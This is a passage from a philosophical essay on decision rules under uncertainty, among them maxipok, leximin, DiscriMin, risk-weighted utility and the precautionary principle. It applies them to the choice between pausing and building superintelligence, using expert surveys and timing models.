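In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes two reasons to give bad outcomes special attention. The first, ambiguity-aversion, is that when we cannot assign sharp probabilities to the possible scenarios, we should decide as if the probabilities were unfavorable. The second, risk-avoidance, is that worse scenarios deserve extra weight in our decisions even if we can give each scenario an exact probability.

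Pessimism about probabilities doesn't lead directly to leximin, although leximin seems a natural partner of ambiguity-aversion because it requires no probabilities. If nothing limits what the probabilities could be, the most pessimistic assumption is that catastrophe is certain under every option, and the options tie again. The chooser needs a subtler pessimism that still allows for the less terrible states. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026), a paper in mechanism design (the study of rules for institutions such as auctions), offers one in the form of a requirement on beliefs called proper robustness. It proves that any mechanism that meets this requirement is optimal under leximin, and that the converse holds if the number of available mechanisms is finite. The theorem uses the version of leximin that counts states, so the problem of how to divide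 them remains.

If the chooser knows at least a range for each probability, ambiguity-aversion can support maxipok instead. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is between 2% and 12% under Pause and between 5% and 15% under Build now. A pessimist who wants to minimize the risk compares the upper bounds, 12% and 15%, and chooses Pause.

Risk-avoidance fits maxipok better, as a calculation with Buchak's own theory of rational choice can show. As Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, explains, she adds a risk function r to the usual probabilities and utilities. One orders an option's outcomes from worst to best and works upward. For an option with three outcomes of values v₁, v₂ and v₃, the formula is

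v₁ + r(P(at least v₂)) × (v₂ − v₁) + r(P(at least v₃)) × (v₃ − v₂).

The chooser starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a probability of one half counts only a quarter, so uncertain gains weigh less and bad outcomes weigh more. Higher powers express stronger risk-avoidance. For the three options, the scores are as follows:

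| Risk function | Build now | Pause | Single project |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 75 | 61.4 | 48 |
| p² | 58.5 | 47.4 | 38.4 |
| p⁵ | 33.4 | 33.6 | 19.7 |
| p¹⁰ | 17.7 | 26.6 | 6.4 |

A moderately risk-avoidant person still chooses Build now. Pause comes out slightly ahead when probabilities are raised to the fifth power and far ahead at the tenth, because 0.96, its probability of an OK outcome, shrinks more slowly than 0.90 or 0.80 at high powers. Whenever the options share a worst outcome, a high enough power favors the option most likely to avoid it, as maxipok does.

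*Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* reports a related finding by Mackenzie (2024), who traced leximin to maximal risk aversion in a model where the chooser has a probability for every state. Extreme risk aversion therefore leads to both maxipok and the state-counting version of leximin, which agree when the states are equally likely. It does not support Single project, which is last in every row of the table.

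Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for worst-case principles in ethics, including the precautionary principle. If she is right, that favors maxipok over leximin as a tie-breaker. But she also shows how to modify both foundations so that worst cases get more attention, but not all of it. A person with that milder attitude might well choose Build now, so risk-avoidance must be strong to justify maxipok.

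### Setting aside the states that make no difference

The protective criterion is a cautious rule that goes beyond maximin and doesn't depend on how finely we divide the states. To compare two options, the chooser sets aside every state in which they turn out equally well, then applies maximin to the states that remain. Barberà and Jackson (1988) compared the rule with maximin and leximin in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*. In decision analysis it is also called DiscriMin. Fortemps and Pirlot (2004), in *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin*, trace the idea to several fields, including logic, welfare economics and cooperative game theory.

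Fortemps and Pirlot illustrate the rule with a manager who assigns five tasks to five workers. Each worker has rated the tasks from 0 to 1, and the manager wants the least satisfied worker to be as satisfied as possible. Three of the possible assignments give the workers these ratings:

| Assignment | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 | Worker 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
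| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Each worker stands for a state. The first worker rates no task above 0.4, so all three assignments tie under maximin. Under DiscriMin, B beats A because they differ only for workers 4 and 5, whose lowest rating is 0.7 in B and 0.6 in A. C beats A for a similar reason. B and C tie because they differ only for workers 3 and 5, and the lower of those two ratings is 0.6 in both assignments. Leximin breaks the tie in favor of C because the higher of the two ratings is 0.8 in C and 0.7 in B.

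Dividing a state into six does not affect DiscriMin, because the new states contain the same outcomes as the old one. However, its ties don't form a consistent ranking. Fortemps and Pirlot give an example with two states, in which option X yields 0.8 and 0.4, Y yields 0.4 and 0.5, and Z yields 0.5 and 0.4. X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, yet X beats Z. DiscriMin is therefore not subject to the theorem of Arrow and Hurwicz, which applies only to rules that rank all the options consistently. Congar and Maniquet (2010) proved in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance* that if only strict preferences must be consistent, just three rules satisfy their conditions, which include a strong form of dominance and indifference to duplicated states. These rules are the protective criterion, its optimistic counterpart, and a combination of the two.

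When catastrophe is the worst outcome of both options, DiscriMin sets aside the states where both end in catastrophe and compares the worst outcomes in the rest. If Pause fails in some but not all of the states where Build now fails, and in no others, then only Build now can still end in catastrophe in the remaining states, so Pause ranks higher. If each option fails in some state where the other succeeds, both can still end in catastrophe in the remaining states, so they tie.

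In the first of these cases, maxipok yields a verdict without any numbers as well. As long as the states do not depend on the choice, any assignment of probabilities must satisfy

P(Build now fails) = P(both fail) + P(only Build now fails) = P(Pause fails) + P(only Build now fails).

The last term cannot be negative, so Pause is no more likely to fail than Build now, whatever the probabilities are. If there is any chance that only Build now fails, Pause is strictly safer. Barberà and colleagues make the underlying point that we can check whether one set of states contains another even if we refuse to count the states.

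The condition is easiest to meet when one option is a safer version of another. Supervised project fails in only half of the states in which Single project fails and in no others, so a follower of maxipok can prefer it without estimating any probabilities.

Pause and Build now are harder to compare, because Pause fails through a permanent halt and Build now fails through a badly programmed superintelligence. Perhaps a halt would become permanent only under institutions so poor that a race to superintelligence would end in disaster too. But there might also be institutions that could manage the race safely but would never lift a halt. In that case each option could fail where the other would succeed, and the chooser has to judge which is more likely to fail.

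## Whether the probabilities maxipok needs can be had

Philosophers usually defend worst-case rules for situations in which nobody has reliable probabilities, and the lack of them is the first of Rawls's conditions for using maximin. Someone who accepts maximin for that reason and then breaks its ties with maxipok seems to contradict herself, because maxipok compares probabilities of catastrophe. She can't use maxipok without those probabilities, but if she has them, she loses her reason for using maximin.

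The contradiction holds only if knowledge of probabilities is all or nothing. A person can have good reason to think one option is more dangerous than another without knowing how dangerous either is, and this comparison is enough to apply maxipok.

### Complete and partial ignorance

In 1921, the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each distinguished risks that people can measure from uncertainty that they cannot. Sunstein thinks such "Knightian" uncertainty is real. He cites the social theorist Jon Elster, who remarked that one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on the number. Sunstein also sees no basis for choosing among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the probability that artificial intelligence will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

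Some economists deny that this kind of uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since we can infer from their choices how likely they think things are. Sunstein answers that his Labrador retrievers also make choices about cars and mysterious noises, and an observer could infer probabilities from those too. Being able to infer these numbers doesn't show that the dogs know the risks, or that anyone should act on the numbers.

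Bostrom defines the probability of a catastrophe as the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have that it will happen, given the evidence now available. A cave is unsafe in this sense if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there, even if the cave is empty. A catastrophe can therefore have a probability even if it has never happened before. But an ordinary decision-maker can't work out the number from the definition alone, and even an ideal observer might settle only on a range.

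Sunstein calls the middle ground "bounded uncertainty". The chooser knows that a probability lies between two limits but has no information about where in that range it falls. If the limits are 1.99% and 2%, she practically knows the probability, but if they are 1% and 99%, she knows almost nothing. Sunstein believes that most regulatory problems fall in between and that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, although he says we currently face some cases of it.

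In those cases maxipok is useless, and Sunstein's advice suggests a different tie-breaker. If two options have roughly equivalent downsides and one has an immeasurably better upside, he recommends choosing that one. In the three-option example, the best outcome is worth 100 under Build now and 90 under Pause. A gap of 10 is not immeasurable, but it is the only difference that matters under his advice, and it favors Build now. A defender of maxipok therefore has to claim that our ignorance is only partial.

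### Knowing the order without the numbers

Suppose that Build now has a probability t of ending in catastrophe, where t is between 5% and 20%. Suppose also that a pause would give engineers time to develop a test that catches 60% of the dangerous designs, and would bring no new dangers. The probability of catastrophe under Pause is then 0.4t, or between 2% and 8%.

Pause is certainly safer, even though the two ranges overlap between 5% and 8%, because both probabilities depend on the same unknown t, and 0.4t is smaller than t whatever t is. Someone who saw only the ranges could not rank the options. In the previous section, a comparison by states sometimes ranked the options without any numbers. Here the chooser must also know that the test would catch some share of dangerous designs, but not the exact share, because any share above zero gives the same order.

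To maximize expected value, she may need to know t itself. Suppose that the futures without a catastrophe are as good on average as in the three-option example, which works out at about 83 for Build now and 64 for Pause. The expected values are then

83 × (1 − t) for Build now, and 64 × (1 − 0.4t) for Pause.

Build now has the higher expected value when t is below about one third, and Pause does when t is above that. If she knew only that t lies between 5% and 50%, she could not choose by expected value, but she could still choose Pause by maxipok.

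Regulators use similar reasoning in what Sunstein calls breakeven analysis. In one of his examples, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, with no probabilities for the points in between. The regulation should go ahead, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

So a person can have the probabilities maxipok needs without having all those that expected value requires. This is the best answer to the charge of contradiction, though maximin still doesn't affect her choice.

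The example's weakest assumption is that pausing brings no new dangers. If the halt has a probability s of becoming permanent, the total risk under Pause is roughly 0.4t + s, and Pause is safer only if s is less than 0.6t. With s at 1%, Pause is still safer over the whole range of t, because 0.6t is at least 3%. But with s at 5%, Pause is safer only if t is above 8.3%, so the chooser no longer knows which option is safer.

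### When the order is unknown

A cautious person can then compare the upper bounds of the two risks, like the pessimist in the previous section. With s at 5%, the risk under Pause lies between 7% and 13%, while the risk under Build now still lies between 5% and 20%, so she chooses Pause. In effect, she again applies maximin, but to probabilities of catastrophe instead of outcomes.

Choosing the lowest upper bound has an advantage over the original maximin, because options seldom have exactly the same upper bound and so rarely tie. It also never conflicts with a ranking that holds at every possible value of t. If Pause is safer than Build now at every value, then Build now is riskier even at the value where Pause is most dangerous, so the highest risk under Build now exceeds the highest risk under Pause.

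But choosing the option with the lowest upper bound has the same main fault as maximin. Suppose the risk is between 1% and 14% under Pause and between 10% and 13% under Build now. Someone following this rule would choose Build now because its upper bound is one percentage point lower, even though Pause might be ten times safer. An option that nobody has studied tends to have a wide range and a high upper bound, so people who follow this rule will tend to prefer options whose dangers are familiar.

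She could instead treat every value in a range as equally likely. The midpoints in the last example are 7.5% for Pause and 11.5% for Build now, so she would choose Pause. Sunstein objects that this is arbitrary, because a person who knows nothing about where in the range a probability lies has no reason to think every value equally likely. Neither method follows from maxipok, so someone who has only ranges must decide how pessimistic to be about the probabilities before she can apply it.

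### What experts have estimated

Bostrom's figure of 10–20% for this century's total existential risk matches several estimates collected in Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19%. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk at one in six. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance that civilization would collapse by the end of the century, though humanity might recover from such a collapse.

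Newer surveys mostly concern artificial intelligence, and the best known dates from 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median estimate was 5%, while the mean was 16.2% because some gave much higher figures.

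Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's reasons and may revise their ratings. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the answers to questions about large-scale deaths that the institute put to its own standing panel in May and June 2026. The panel had 339 experts when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues described it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

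| Survey | Outcome | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous AI capabilities cause, for example, over a million deaths by 2030 | No new safeguards | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Slow AI progress | Median 2% |
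| Forecasting Research Institute | The same | Rapid AI progress | Median 10% |

Only the question in the first row is about an existential catastrophe or something close to one. Humanity could recover from the deaths of a million people, and probably from the deaths of 10% of the world's population. The figures in the other rows can therefore be much higher than the same experts' estimates of existential risk.

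Applying maxipok requires knowing the probability of catastrophe under both Build now and Pause. Saeri and colleagues provide the closest estimates. Their experts judged that, without new safeguards, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With what the researchers called pragmatic mitigations, the number fell to five. These estimates compare two policies, but neither policy is a pause, and financial losses of $100 billion could count as a catastrophe under the study's definition.

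The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters put the risk at 10% if AI progress turns out to be rapid and 2% if it turns out to be slow, but this does not show that deliberately slowing AI would reduce the risk by that much. Progress could be slow simply because the technology is hard to build. If governments slowed it by force, some developers might continue in secret. Only an estimate of the risk following a decision to slow AI would help a follower of maxipok.

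Other estimates assume one option and have no counterpart for the alternative. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents in a 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. To choose between the options, one would also need his estimate with a slowdown.

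These surveys also leave out permanent stagnation, which is how Pause fails in the three-option example. Respondents estimating deaths or disempowerment caused by AI would not count that outcome, so treating their answers as the total risk of each option would make a pause look safer than it is.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI, ranging from under 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, though it notes that people use "doom" for different outcomes. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to nearly the same question as in the 2023 survey was between 40% and 60%, but the audience had chosen to attend, and the organizers had added the condition that AI development continue unimpeded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the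 wording of the 2023 survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety, which suggests that skill in building AI systems does not make someone a good judge of their danger.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. Because these models learn from human writing, their answers add little independent evidence.

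If the extreme estimates set the limits of a range, choosing the option with the lowest upper bound can't separate the options. But people who disagree about the level of risk may still agree on which option is safer. Someone who puts the risk of building now at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both believe that better testing would halve it. A survey for followers of maxipok would ask each expert about both options and count how many consider each one safer.

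The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of national security experts. A majority put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above what they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. Maxipok instead requires comparing the risks of the available options, because the right choice is the one with the lowest risk, whether or not that risk is tolerable.

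### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Bostrom's warning about hidden mistakes in risk analyses, which he credits to Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Suppose that physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw in their reasoning, and that the risk would be 1% if there were one. The total probability is

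0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in ten thousand. This is a hundred times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term.

Such errors can reverse the ranking of two options. A second experiment might have a calculated risk of one in 100,000, ten times that of the first, but rest on a much better established theory. If the chance of a serious flaw is only 0.1%, and the risk given a flaw is again 1%, the total risk is about 0.00001 + 0.00001, or one in 50,000. That is about a fifth of the first experiment's total risk.

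If the analyses of both options are equally likely to be flawed, and the risk given a flaw is the same for both, their ranking doesn't change. Suppose the analyses behind the 4% for Pause and the 10% for Build now each have a one-in-five chance of being flawed, and the risk given a flaw is 30%. The total risks are then 9.2% and 14%. Pause is still safer, but its advantage shrinks from 6 percentage points to 4.8. A follower of maxipok therefore has to worry most about errors that affect one option more than the other. Such errors are more likely in the analysis of the less familiar option, but neither option has been tried, since nobody has ever enforced a worldwide halt to a major technology or built a superintelligence.

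### Risk per century and risk over the whole future

Most of the estimates above cover a period of years or a single century, whereas an OK outcome requires humanity to avoid existential catastrophe for good. Thorstad calls the risk within one period "period risk" and the risk over the whole future "cumulative risk". If the risk is r in every century, the cumulative risk over N centuries is

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

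At 20% per century, humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries.

Thorstad applies this formula to Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by 10⁻⁸ would be worth at least 10⁸ lives. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting the billion years (ten million centuries) that Bostrom assumes, the risk would have to fall below about two in a million per century and stay there. Many longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, put the current risk at 15–20% per century, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. Bostrom's small reduction in cumulative risk would therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, in every century.

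The same high risk makes the future shorter in expectation. If a billion people live in each century and each century carries a 20% risk of extinction, the expected number of future lives is not Bostrom's 10¹⁶ but only about

10⁹ × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 4 × 10⁹.

Background risk is the risk from other sources that an action does not reduce. Thorstad infers that when background risk is high, preventing any particular catastrophe is less valuable, because another would probably end humanity soon afterwards.

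Thorstad illustrates this with a cost estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagined spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. In the most favorable of their three models, each year of life saved costs between 12.5 cents and $5. With a total risk of 20% per century, he puts the cost at $50 to $200. If the spending lowers the risk only in the present century, he puts it at $250 to $1,000.

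This result implies that high existential risk weakens the case of people who warn about it, unless the risk soon falls to a permanently low level. Both sides of the debate usually assume that high risk strengthens that case. Thorstad calls the claim that the risk will soon fall in this way the "Time of Perils Hypothesis", and he doubts it.

Thorstad's calculations are a bigger problem for the argument for maxipok from the size of the future than for the ranking of options. Suppose the original figures in the three-option example cover only this century, and let L be the chance that humanity avoids existential catastrophe in all later centuries if it gets through this one. If L is the same under every option, the chances of an OK outcome are 0.96L for Pause, 0.90L for Build now and 0.80L for Single project. The order is the same however small L is. Thorstad doubts that people today can do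 much about risks a thousand centuries ahead, and if he is right, a follower of maxipok can concentrate on the near future.

But an option that changes later risks even slightly can outweigh a large difference now. Suppose that Pause has a 96% chance of getting humanity through this century and leaves a risk of 1% in each of the next ten, while Build now has a 90% chance and leaves a risk of 0.1%. Over the eleven centuries, the chance of survival is

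0.96 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 87% for Pause, and 0.90 × 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 89% for Build now.

Superintelligence is an obvious candidate for such an effect, since it might help humanity to deal with its other dangers.

Thorstad also argues, more generally, that if earlier calculations omitted several factors that change the result by orders of magnitude, today's calculations probably omit others. This is model error again, and it affects his own figures as much as Bostrom's.

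### A pause of twenty years

Background risk changes the ranking directly when one option takes longer than another. Suppose that building superintelligence today has a 10% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, and that 20 years of safety research would lower this to 6%. During the pause humanity remains exposed to other existential risks, such as engineered pandemics, with a total probability h each year. Suppose finally that a successful superintelligence would put an end to these other risks. The chance of an OK outcome is 90% if we build at once. If we pause, it is

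(1 − h)²⁰ × 0.94,

because humanity first has to get through the 20 years and then through the launch.

| Background risk per year | Build at once | Pause for 20 years, then build |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 92.1% |
| about 0.22% | 90% | about 90% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 85.0% |

The break-even point of 0.22% a year is about 20% a century. Ord's 16.6% and the conference's 19% are both below that, even though they include the risk from AI as well as the background risk. On those estimates, the pause is safer. But the risk may not be spread evenly over the century. The years just before superintelligence could be unusually dangerous if weaker AI systems help people make new weapons.

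The length of the pause matters too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs background risk against launch risk in the same way. The best time to launch is when another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch by no more than the background risk would lower it. If launch risk falls by the same proportion each year and the background risk is 0.25%, a 20-year pause is worse than building at once, but a pause of four or five years is slightly better than either.

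Two assumptions in the example are questionable. The first is that superintelligence would end all other risks. If it left them unchanged, humanity would face them for the same number of years whether it paused or not, so the pause would be safer at any level of background risk. The second is that the pause ends on schedule. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, a 2.3% chance that the pause becomes permanent would cancel its advantage.

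Bostrom takes that danger seriously in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he describes how decision-makers might think "not today" each time the launch date arrives, until a brief moratorium has become a lasting ban. He also warns that hardware could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends, and that the apparatus for enforcing a worldwide ban could push the world toward totalitarianism. If these warnings are right, the 6% in the example is too low.

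Bostrom does not apply maxipok in this paper, however. He takes a "person-affecting" perspective, asking what would be best for people alive now, and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. By this standard, every death during a pause counts against pausing, even if humanity survives. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation. In his simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%.

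When waiting makes the launch safer, Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the yearly rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are people's yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. He sets m₀ at 2.5%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 years, and m₁ at about 0.07%. In the example of the 20-year pause, p₀ is 10% and r is about 2.55%, since that rate takes 10% down to 6% in 20 years. The number in brackets is then about 0.2, so Bostrom's model recommends launching immediately.

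He then considers models in which safety research proceeds at different speeds. In these models, it is often best to reach a finished system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers would learn most once they could study the finished system.

Bostrom warns that his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. In a preface to an online version, he writes that he had also planned to analyze which timing minimizes existential risk, but set this aside for future work that "might never get done". Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the exclusive focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. In a note, Bostrom recalls arguing in 2003 that even very long delays could in theory be best from the impersonal perspective if they lower existential risk.

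The best waiting time depends heavily on this choice of standard. In the formula, a follower of maxipok would replace the yearly risk that a person dies with the yearly risk that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1% before a successful launch and zero afterwards, the number in brackets rises to about 2.65, and the best waiting time rises from zero to about 38 years.

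## Whether lowering the probability of catastrophe can take absolute priority

If a strict follower of maxipok knows that Pause is safer than Build now, she will choose Pause. She would do so even if its advantage were one in a million instead of six percentage points, and even if Build now led to a perfect future whenever it avoided catastrophe. She gives safety lexical priority, so other considerations count only when the probabilities of catastrophe are exactly equal.

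Most arguments about this kind of absolute priority come from a debate over the precautionary principle, which calls for measures against serious threats even before scientists have fully established them. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a well-known version. Philosophers have tried to turn the principle into an exact decision rule, and one of the resulting rules has the same structure as maxipok.

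### Two options that are equally dangerous

Peterson (2006) argued in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that no version of the principle is reasonable for decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes. Under one version he considered, PP(α), we should prefer whichever of two acts is less likely to have a fatal outcome, and be indifferent if both are equally likely to have one. PP(α) becomes maxipok if we replace "fatal outcome" with "existential catastrophe".

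Peterson showed that PP(α) conflicts with a condition he called covariance. Other things being equal, an option should become better when a bad outcome becomes less likely. The three-option example can show the conflict if we swap the odds of the two OK outcomes under Pause:

| Option | Catastrophe | Future worth 40 | Future worth 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4% | 50% | 46% |
| Pause with swapped odds | 4% | 46% | 50% |

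The second version yields 90 in every state where the first yields 40, and 40 in every state where the first yields 90. Under maxipok the two are equally good, because each has a 96% chance of an OK outcome. Covariance requires preferring the second, because it makes the worse of the two futures less likely. These verdicts are inconsistent. Dominance doesn't rank the two versions, since the second is worse in the states where the first yields 90.

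A follower of maxipok could escape the contradiction by denying that the future worth 90 is better than the future worth 40, since swapping their odds would then make no difference. But she would also have to be indifferent between getting 90 for certain and getting 40 for certain, and hardly anyone is.

Peterson's proof also assumed dominance and a complete, consistent ranking of all acts. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objected that such assumptions exclude the cases for which people want the principle, namely those where they do not know all the possible outcomes or cannot weigh one kind of value against another.

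Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, answers much of this objection by proving the result without a complete ranking. He assumes only that the chooser can say which options are acceptable in any given choice. For example, she may be torn between two moral views, one that ranks Build now first, Pause second and Single project third, and another that ranks them in the reverse order. She might accept either Build now or Single project, and reject Pause because neither view puts it first. Stewart's theorem still applies to her, although she has no single ranking. It also applies if, in many cases, she can't say which of two events is more likely.

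The contradiction requires only that the chooser can compare one pair of outcomes in both value and likelihood. In Stewart's proof, both outcomes are fatal and one is worse than the other. For instance, one option might carry a 3% risk of permanent torment for everyone and a 1% risk of painless extinction, while another carries a 1% risk of torment and a 3% risk of extinction. The total risk is 4% either way, so PP(α) again requires indifference. The theorem does not cover a chooser who cannot list the outcomes, but Stewart doubts that the precautionary principle has any interesting use then.

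The trouble comes from the second part of PP(α), which requires indifference whenever the risks are equal. Stewart says in a note that a defender of precaution may want to appeal to other considerations in such cases. The defender can then keep the first part, which always ranks the less dangerous option higher.

### Risks that nothing can outweigh

Peterson's second theorem challenges that first part. It uses a weaker version of the principle, PP(δ), which does not mention ties. Under this version, we should prefer the act that is less likely to be fatal if the two fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. Peterson thought that no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject this.

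Boyer-Kassem rejected PP(δ), partly because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. If one option carries a 3% risk of extinction and a separate 3% risk of permanent stagnation, and another carries a 4% risk of extinction, PP(δ) compares 3% with 4%. This objection does not apply to Maxipok, which compares the totals, 6% and 4%.

The theorem sets PP(δ) against what Peterson called an Archimedean condition. The condition requires that, if a good outcome becomes less likely and a mediocre one more likely, some non-negligible reduction in the risk of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for the loss. For example, moving one percentage point of probability under Pause from the future worth 90 to the future worth 40 lowers the expected value by 0.5. Moving 1.25 points from catastrophe to the future worth 40 then brings the expected value back to 61.4. The resulting chances are 2.75%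 for catastrophe, 52.25% for the future worth 40 and 45% for the future worth 90.

Someone who chooses by expected value is indifferent between this option and the original Pause, but a strict follower of maxipok prefers this option because it is safer. Peterson proved that PP(δ), the Archimedean condition, dominance and a complete ranking cannot all hold.

Stewart again needs much less. He replaces the Archimedean condition with the claim that at least one pair of options exists in which the more dangerous one is acceptable, although it is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. Consider these two:

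| Option | Catastrophe | Future worth 40 | Future worth 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 4% | 90% | 6% |
| Riskier | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The expected values are 41.4 and 83. If a difference of one percentage point is large enough for PP(δ) to apply, then PP(δ) forbids the riskier option, so anyone who thinks that option is even permissible must reject PP(δ).

Boyer-Kassem mainly objects that the Archimedean condition assumes what defenders of precaution deny. They hold that some outcomes are so bad that no benefit can compensate for the risk of them, and that fatal and nonfatal outcomes are incommensurable in that sense. Stewart replies that his version does not assume that fatal and nonfatal outcomes are comparable, because a person can find an option acceptable without ranking it above or level with the alternative. He is right, but a strict follower of maxipok can still deny that any such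 pair of options exists. The second theorem therefore does not refute her, but it shows that she must forbid the riskier option in every pair of this kind, however much better its OK outcomes are.

### A second level for ties

A rule that keeps the strict priority but avoids the indifference already exists. The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed it in 2021 as a model of the precautionary principle. They give each outcome two utilities, as Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, explains. The first, u₁, is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else. The second, u₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. The chooser calculates an expected utility for each:

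EU₁(A) = −P(catastrophe under A), and EU₂(A) = the expected value of u₂ under A.

She picks the option with the highest EU₁ and compares EU₂ only if the EU₁ values are equal. If u₂ is the scale from the three-option example, the pairs (EU₁, EU₂) are (−0.04, 61.4) for Pause, (−0.10, 75) for Build now and (−0.20, 48) for Single project, so she ranks Pause first. Pause with swapped odds has (−0.04, 63.4) and beats the original Pause, as covariance requires. Stefánsson observes that the model implies maxipok if extinction is the catastrophe.

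The lexical model satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity, which implies that any outcome, however bad, is worth risking for something better if the risk is small enough. Suppose someone can either have a future worth 40 for certain or gamble on a future worth 90 at some risk of catastrophe. By expected value, she should gamble if the risk is below about 56%, but under the lexical model she must refuse even if the risk is one in a billion.

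Plain maxipok satisfies continuity because it is a two-valued utility, on which 40 and 90 are equally good and she has nothing better to gamble for. Once the second level ranks 90 above 40, no chance of getting 90 can justify any additional risk of catastrophe. Adding the second level therefore removes the indifference but violates continuity.

Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that this is the true structure of value. Bartha and DesRoches offer a practical defense that does not assume it is. They argue that in some high-stakes decisions, the values and probabilities are too indeterminate to apply standard decision theory or to tell whether continuity holds. In others, they argue, no realistic benefit would outweigh the additional risk, even if some fantastic benefit would.

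A variant of Arzac's formula for investors, which subtracts a fixed penalty for ruin, shows how this second possibility could arise. Suppose the chooser ranks options by expected value minus 10,000 times the probability of catastrophe, on the scale where the best future is worth 100. No two options can differ by more than 100 in expected value, so a difference in risk above one percentage point always decides the choice. She accepts trade-offs in principle, but between Pause, Build now and Single project she makes the same choices as a strict follower of maxipok.

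She would have to justify so large a penalty, however. Losing the best future subtracts only 100 on this scale, and the expected values already include that loss, so she cannot justify the penalty by the size of the future. She would need another reason, such as the loyalty to a shared human project that Adams describes.

### More than one possible catastrophe

A rule with absolute priorities also has to guide how to divide money and effort among several dangers. Critics often call precaution irrational because, they say, it has no good answer to this problem. In *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle*, Steel and Bartha (2023) respond by extending the lexical model to the problem and proving which divisions of resources are best under different assumptions.

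What we should minimize depends on whether more than one catastrophe can occur. Stefánsson reports that if several can, and all are equally bad, we should minimize their expected number. But some catastrophes are what Steel and Bartha call terminal, meaning that nothing that happens afterwards makes any difference. For these we should minimize the probability that one occurs.

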